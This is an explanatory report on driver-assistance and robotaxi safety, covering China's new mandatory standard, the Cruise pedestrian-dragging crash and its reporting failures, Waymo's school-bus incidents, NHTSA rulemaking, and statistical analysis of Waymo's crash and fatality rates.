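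Much of this was already policy. A notice that the ministry and the market regulator issued on 28 February, a month before the crash, had tightened control over software updates and told manufacturers not to mislead buyers. Work on a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance had begun in 2024, according to a ministry statement in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The deaths seem to have strengthened an existing demand, as the Chatsworth collision did for train control. *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布*, a People's Daily Online report by 孙 (2026), lists frequent crashes from driver misuse among the reasons for the standard.

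Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s in September 2025 because their motorway driver-assistance system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. The remedy, like Tesla's, was a software update.

The government issued the standard, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers combined driver assistance, which 70% of new passenger cars in China have, according to Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard sets separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, change lanes, or follow a navigation route. Manufacturers must pass track and road tests, submit documents for inspection, record data, and train users. According to the ministry's statement in 新京报, each added track scenario has a set procedure and conditions for passing, and the requirements for detecting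 the driver's state are more detailed than those in the United Nations regulation on driver assistance. Under the draft of September 2025, misuse would have locked drivers out of the system for at least 30 minutes, according to a headline on the page of *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), published by the business news service 第一财经.

The effectiveness of the track tests will depend on the scenarios and the criteria for passing. For a barrier like the one in Anhui, a demanding test would require the car to stop from its highest permitted speed without the driver's help. At 120 km/h, with fairly firm braking of 5 m/s², it would have to start braking 111 metres away. The SU7 would have passed a test that required only a warning to the driver before impact.

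The limits on updates matter most for learned controllers, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation. Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association, said that any update affecting automated driving control must now go through safety validation that includes road tests. This requirement will slow down dangerous updates, and presumably useful ones too. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, which quotes Cui, adds that phrases such as "L2.9", which imply a system just short of automated driving, will lose their marketing power. A companion standard for automated driving systems follows in July 2027.

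China's authorities still place much of the responsibility on drivers. In October 2025 a Changan car with driver assistance on hit a broken-down truck on an expressway, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named overreliance and distraction as the primary causes, much as the NTSB had after the Williston crash nine years earlier.

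The American and Chinese measures demanded different things from manufacturers, and each leaves something unsettled.

| Measure | What the manufacturer must provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting order, 2021 | Data on serious crashes | How far cars drove without crashing |
| Tesla recall, 2023 | A fix | Whether drivers behave differently afterwards |
| Benavides verdict, 2025 | Compensation | Whether the design changes |
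| Xiaomi recall, 2025 | A fix | Whether it covers the next unusual obstacle |
| Chinese standard, 2027 | A passed test | Hazards that the tests leave out |

A compulsory test has a clear advantage over the others because it can block the sale of a system with a known failure. After Williston, a test with a trailer across the road would have been easy to write, and a car that failed it could not have been approved for sale with the system switched on. The United States had no such test, and American manufacturers certify their own cars, so a Tesla drove under another trailer less than three years later. But a manufacturer can tune a system to pass known scenarios without making it safe in ones nobody thought of, so reports from the road are still needed to find those.

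### Do assisted cars crash less often?

Manufacturers reply that counting deaths is misleading, because human drivers kill people too. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Musk has claimed that if every car had had Autopilot, it would have saved about half of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year. The basic point is sound, because a list of fatal crashes can't show that assisted driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving without data on miles driven.

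Tesla's own figures do count them. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with a national average of one per 702,000 miles. That is a ninefold difference, but the two figures count different things. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national figure covers crashes reported to the police. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of those. On that basis the national average becomes roughly

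$$\frac{702{,}000}{0.18} = 3.9 \text{ million miles per airbag crash}$$

and Tesla's advantage shrinks from nine times to about 1.6.

The remaining difference may have other causes. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners differ from the average driver. Drivers may switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. The figures also measure the car and its driver together. If a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the mile counts in Autopilot's favour.

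An earlier claim of this kind relied on incomplete data. When NHTSA closed its Williston inquiry in 2017, it reported that crash rates in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and found that mileage was missing for most of the 43,781 cars. Among the 5,714 with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the result doesn't show that automatic steering caused crashes, but it undermined NHTSA's figure. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes.

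A fair comparison would count crashes the same way for the same models on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report both crashes and the miles driven with these systems on, but NHTSA's 2021 order requires them to report only the crashes.

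## Driverless taxis in the United States

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has an automated driving system and nobody at the wheel, so no one in the car can correct its mistakes. Its operator relies instead on the car's ability to carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, and to ask remote staff for help. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured woman along the street while carrying out a fallback manoeuvre. In Austin in 2026, a remote worker gave a robotaxi a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that had stopped to let passengers on or off.

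### The Cruise crash

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021. It needed one state permit to run cars without a safety driver and another to charge for rides. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company to halve its fleet. By that autumn, Cruise was on poor terms with the city because its cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews.

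At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024).

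| Seconds from impact | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | Accelerates from 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating, now at 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Holds 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | | Starts to brake and steer right at 19.1 mph |
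| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The front left wheel runs over her | Keeps braking |
| 1.78 | | Stops |
| 1.83 | | Starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | | Stops about 20 feet further on |

Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where other road users would go. While the woman was in the robotaxi's lane, the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car sped up by 8 mph. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other precautions. Koopman points out that accelerating also left less time to react to anything unexpected.

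The software checked the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman against the robotaxi's own route, but not against each other. 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, those paths pointed to a collision between her and the Nissan. The predictions were already good enough to show the danger, so a more accurate prediction model would not have fixed the problem.

Exponent's figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent says it might have hit her anyway. Exponent calculates that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. A human driver probably would have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But Exponent accepts that an attentive human would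 have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi's sensors registered the collision correctly. The software used the woman's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. The car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

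Cruise had specified an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but a move to the outermost lane after the kind of side impact that the software wrongly detected here. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but someone had mislabelled the lane's edge on its map, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop and drove on. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the detected impact location or the map had been correct.

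The software had also stopped classifying the object as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response after the collision, because Cruise had programmed it to treat anything other than a vehicle or large object as a person. A similar rule would have been useful in Uber's test car in Tempe before its crash. In San Francisco the rule was not enough, because the response also depended on the software's estimate of the person's position.

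One of the robotaxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind these events. The main weakness was in the design requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, so it is a reasonable fallback after a flat tyre or a failed sensor. After a collision, it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Cruise's software could not determine whether anyone was. A safety case would need a separate argument for the fallback manoeuvre, which would have to address the possibility that the car has just run someone over.

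Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a robotaxi wait for a remote worker's assessment before moving. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly.

A robotaxi can instead stay where it stops after a crash, as one did in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The car, operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a student who had run out between queuing cars. It had been travelling at 17 mph, and it stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The student reported minor injuries. She was not trapped, so the crash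 didn't test whether the car could have detected a person underneath it, though a car doesn't need to detect one if it stays still.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, and it appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials ask about it. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials didn't ask about it.

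NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but the DMV waited ten days for one. Reporters saw a clip that stopped before the robotaxi hit the woman. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise also had to file written reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. A paralegal prepared the first two with little supervision, and neither mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise's third report, on 2 November, described the dragging, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

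Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits Submitting False Report*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise's sharing of the video that day is some evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging, but it does not explain why a second report, nine days after the crash, still left the dragging out.

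Cruise's financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company of its kind. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The criminal fine was $500,000, under an agreement that, according to Claims Journal (2024), lasts three years.

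Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage, and General Motors eventually shut the company down. Koopman argues that Cruise had to stop operating mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, rather than because of the crash itself. That seems likely, although nobody can know whether the DMV would have let the cars keep operating if Cruise had told it everything on the first day.

California could stop Cruise quickly because the company needed a state permit to run driverless taxis. Federal law required no such permit, so NHTSA had none to withdraw. The agency could seek a recall or penalise false reporting, and it penalised Cruise almost a year after the crash.

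### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States. In 2025 its cars passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. American law requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and folds out its stop arm to let children on or off. Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year. Waymo said it had finished updating its software by 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December.

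On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out. No one was hurt.

The software had done the right thing by stopping, and Waymo's backup made the outcome worse. The cause of the worker's mistake is not yet known, since the NTSB has published only preliminary findings. But even a careful worker may not be reliable enough for this job. Suppose that cars ask this question 1,000 times, that the signals are on in half of those cases, and that workers miss active signals one time in 100. Then

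$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 5$$

cars drive past a bus illegally. These numbers are invented, but they show why a worker's "No" shouldn't be enough on its own. Waymo could require a second worker to agree, or keep the car waiting until its own sensors also show that the arms have folded. Either would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus for no reason, which is a small price for not driving past children.

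Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. This doesn't excuse Waymo, but it shows that human drivers set a low standard here. An authority that fines one driver has little effect on the other four, but one that gets Waymo to change its software or remote-assistance procedures can affect the whole fleet.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's recall had worked. It covers 2,895 cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update.

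That fact doesn't show whether the update helped. Nearly a year passed between the update and the investigation, but the school year had been running for only about three months before the update, so most incidents would have come afterwards even if the update had changed nothing. To find that out, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in each period and how many they passed. It can already conclude that the fix was incomplete, because the cars kept breaking a rule that allows no exceptions. The January case shows how a car can break that rule even after first stopping correctly.

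Waymo's cars have had problems with construction zones as well as school buses. In 2026 the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended its motorway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

NHTSA is also investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, because of 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. The cars changed lanes improperly, responded poorly to other vehicles and hit stationary objects, including a large rubbish container. One person had a minor injury. The cars had safety monitors on board, as in Tempe. Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* reports that a monitor is recorded as trying to intervene in only one of the crashes.

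### A planned test of driving competence

NHTSA is planning a rule for testing how automated driving systems behave. The agency intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a safe system must be able to do, and to set an objective, repeatable test for each. It would also choose measures for tracking safety on the road. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He says manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply.

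Competence tests would address a gap in American regulation. Existing federal standards cover parts such as brakes and lights, but none requires a test of whether the software can drive. One test might have the car approach a stopped school bus from behind, from the opposite direction and from a side street, by day and at night. The car would pass if it stopped each time and stayed stopped until the bus's signals turned off.

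The incidents above suggest how hard it would be to write good tests. The Waymo car in Austin would have passed a test that ended when it stopped, so a useful one would have to include the remote staff. A short series of runs would also miss occasional failures. A car that wrongly passes one bus in 100 has a probability of

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

of getting through 20 runs without a mistake. For a crash like Cruise's, somebody would first have to think of putting a dummy under the car. Cruise's own staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the robotaxi should have tracked the pedestrian through the first collision.

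Press reports link the planned rule to the robotaxi incidents, but the evidence is thin. Two versions of the same Bloomberg article describe the link differently. The Claims Journal version calls the rule an attempt "to address mishaps". *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman) says only that the government is developing the rule while the industry deals with mishaps. It adds that NHTSA will keep using recalls and enforcement for individual incidents.

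The Office of Management and Budget's entry for the rule gives the reason as a "patchwork" of state laws that companies have to navigate, and doesn't mention accidents. It classifies the rule as deregulatory. The incidents may have made the work more urgent, but NHTSA would have had a motive for a national standard without them.

The first step is an advance notice, in which NHTSA asks for comments before drafting a rule. The agency planned to issue it in October 2026 but appears to have missed that date. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on 19 November, covers the agency's recent proposals and its events up to mid-December but does not list the notice.

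The research behind the standard may also finish late. In July 2026 the government announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of the engineering society SAE to gather data and develop a national standard, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). If the partnership began then, it would end in July 2029, six months after Morrison's target.

### Removing the old rules first

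The government is moving faster to remove requirements that assume a human driver. In March and April 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to four other standards. National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) gives a harmless example. Cars must carry a tyre information label on the "driver's side", which a car without driving controls doesn't have. NHTSA would let manufacturers put the label on the left.

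The more important proposal, issued on 26 June, would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that have no manual driving controls. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, and onboard equipment would have to control the brakes, so a company couldn't rely on braking commands sent from outside the car. In October NHTSA also proposed easing some lighting requirements and standardising the optional cyan lamps that show other road users a car is driving itself.

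Each of these changes is reasonable on its own, since nobody in a driverless car needs a mirror and a passenger could cause a crash by stepping on a brake pedal. The pedal rule held back vehicles designed without manual controls, though companies could still run driverless services with converted ordinary cars, as Cruise did with the Chevrolet Bolt. The problem is that NHTSA is removing such barriers before it has a test of whether the software can drive. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, on the same day as the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew a planned voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

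The Department of Transportation put both parts of this policy into a national strategy on 3 September 2026. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department promises the first competence standards for automated vehicles, along with fewer regulatory barriers and wider commercial use.

That day Tesla also began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every federal standard that applied to it. NHTSA immediately opened an audit of the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that certain standards did not apply.

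Under self-certification, Tesla decided which rules applied to the Cybercab and put it into service before having to show NHTSA its reasoning. Even if the agency's audit finds that Tesla was right about every standard, it will not establish that the car drives safely, because no federal standard yet covers its driving.

### Should one operator's failure bind the others?

Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Aleksandar Bauranov, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this repeated Cruise's mistake of moving after a collision. He says NHTSA's database contains other cases in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, but he doesn't say how many.

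NHTSA can order a recall only for vehicles that share a defect, so a recall of Cruise's cars did not affect Waymo's. Bauranov wants Congress to let the agency issue safety directives to every operator. When one company's cars revealed a hazard, NHTSA would describe the dangerous behaviour and set a deadline by which every other company would have to test its own cars for it, correct any problem and demonstrate the result. NHTSA would not tell the companies how to write their software.

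He models this on the FAA's airworthiness directives, but the comparison is looser than he suggests. Those directives normally cover aircraft or parts of the same design, which makes them closer to recalls. In his own example, after the Air France crash, the new speed sensors went only to certain Airbus models, while the stall training applied to airline pilots generally. A robotaxi directive would resemble the training requirement, since it would deal with behaviour that any operator's cars might share.

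Robotaxi companies use different software, so the combination that caused the dragging, a wrong impact location and a mislabelled map, may never occur in another company's cars. Defining the hazard by the car's behaviour largely solves this problem, because any operator can put a dummy under a car on a test track and see whether the car moves.

A behavioural rule can be wrong for some situations. A ban on moving after any collision would have kept Cruise's car still, but it would also leave cars stopped in fast motorway traffic after a scraped bumper. NHTSA, which lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, would need to word each directive narrowly.

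The cost of investigating every failure at every rival is a stronger objection for a new company with a few dozen cars than for Waymo, so large operators might even welcome directives. But new companies have the least experience and probably the most to learn from others' crashes. Because Waymo provides almost all the rides, a recall of its cars already covers most of the rides at risk. A directive would add the most when a small operator discovers a hazard that Waymo's cars share.

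The objection with the most at stake is that requiring safety guarantees could delay robotaxis. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and if robotaxis turn out to be much safer than human drivers, delaying them will lead to more deaths. The effect so far is small, because robotaxis have driven only about 200 million miles. At the American average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed about two people over that distance.

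If automated cars eventually prevented 10,000 deaths a year, delaying their whole introduction by one month would result in more than 800 additional deaths.

Whether directives would cause such a delay depends mostly on how NHTSA used them. Operators could usually keep their cars in service while testing them, as airlines often do with their planes while they carry out a required repair. Unrepaired hazards also cause delay. Cruise's service in San Francisco ended after one crash, and Bauranov argues that the public will accept a new technology's failures only if it sees that the failures don't recur. He may overestimate how closely people follow the industry's record. NHTSA has already tried a mild version of his idea. In July 2026 Morrison told all the self-driving companies to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews, a problem that Cruise's cars had caused in San Francisco three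 years earlier.

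## What Waymo's mileage can and cannot prove

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its mileage in detail, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is enough to show that they are in injury crashes far less often than human drivers on the same kinds of city streets. Deaths are much rarer, so the mileage is not yet enough to show whether the cars also kill fewer people.

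### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet is involved in deaths at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that each death is independent of the others. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A dangerous fleet is unlikely to keep a clean record for long, so a clean record is evidence against a high rate. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would have produced such a good record less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 5% gives

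$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore about $3/n$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its cars were no worse than that, a company would need

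$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Each death raises the number of miles needed. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the company needs about 435 million miles. With three deaths, it needs about 710 million. Measuring the death rate precisely takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which corresponds to 8.8 billion miles of driving. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, that would take more than 40 years.

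### Three deaths

By February 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, which Issues in Science and Technology called somewhat better than the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million. The best estimate of Waymo's rate is 1.0, but a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had no deaths over that distance, or five. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with a death rate anywhere from about one-ninth of the human rate to three times it.

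A third person has since died in a crash involving a Waymo. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists the three fatal crashes known by early October and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up that included an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates that crash to January 2025. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

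Waymo's mileage figures stop in June and leave out Dallas, so the mileage at the time of the third death has to be estimated. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, which implies that Waymo added roughly 16 million a month from then until June. At that rate, it would have driven about 320 million by early October.

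| Date | Deaths | Million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| June 2026 | 2 | 271 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| October 2026 | 3 | About 320 | 0.94 | 0.19 to 2.7 |

The human rate of 1.1 falls well inside all three intervals. One more death would raise the latest estimate by a third. In November, a truck hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix, in a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Waymo said the truck was going over 80 mph.

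The comparison with 1.1 is also unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the table counts against Waymo every death in a crash involving one of its cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the national method gives one crash per 200 miles, while the table's method gives each car one crash per 100 miles. The national rate also includes motorways, where Waymo did little of its driving.

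*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a better benchmark. From 2021 to 2024, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about seven fatal crashes in 320 million miles, and it had three. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have three or fewer about 8% of the time. This is encouraging, but weaker than the usual standard of evidence. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

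### Injury crashes

Injuries are common enough to allow a much clearer comparison. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table uses its figures up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
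|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

An injury to anyone in the crash counts, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. A crash counts as "serious injury or death" only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For the first row, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to police, and raises the human rate to account for them.

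These methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. Over 7.1 million miles, the researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The latest paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

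The differences between crash types also make sense, because a careful driver can avoid running a red light but can do less about being hit from behind. In the figures to June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169.

### Would an outsider get the same result?

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies, and the company has a financial interest in the results. Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and removed duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% were at least possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless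 cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), or 81% fewer crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own result. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's rate at less than a third of the human one.

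The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times say companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Waymo replies that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports. Cruise's false report shows that the threat of investigation doesn't always deter companies, but Waymo would have to be hiding several hundred injury crashes for underreporting to explain its whole advantage.

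The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes or for the busiest streets. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, so most of it probably comes from which streets each study counts.

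A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own count of its injury crashes, which includes minor and alleged injuries, with the lower human rates. Waymo's rate is then 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against human rates of 1.49 overall and 1.27 in San Francisco, so its advantage shrinks to 55% and 47%. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark. The comparison isn't a good estimate of Waymo's safety, though, because the periods don't match and the definitions differ in a way that works against Waymo.

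Another complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but neither shows that its cars match a careful driver, which is the standard in the new British and United Nations rules. Human drivers may also do worse partly because their cars are older. Swiss Re, an insurer, and Waymo tested this in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

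Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault. In the same study, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

About half of the Waymos in those crashes were empty, which biases the injury figures by lowering the number of people who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

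The objection about roads is harder to answer. The published comparison covers surface streets in cities with almost no snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data don't record it. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The results also don't cover motorways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo from motorways in November 2026 after a string of incidents.

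Part of the fall in Waymo's reported crash rate must come from a change in reporting rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes of all kinds fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts.

### When the software changes

Waymo combines all its driverless miles since 2020, but it has changed the software and hardware many times. The older miles are therefore only indirect evidence about the current version. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that splitting them by version would leave too few for each, and that it checks each release against its safety case before using it.

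This matters more for deaths than for injuries. At 16 million miles a month, a new release would have about 11 injury crashes in its first month if it matched the fleet's average, and about 60 if it only matched a human driver. Waymo would notice the difference within weeks. But 16 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 3 deaths per 16 million miles, or about 19 per 100 million, which is far too high to be reassuring.

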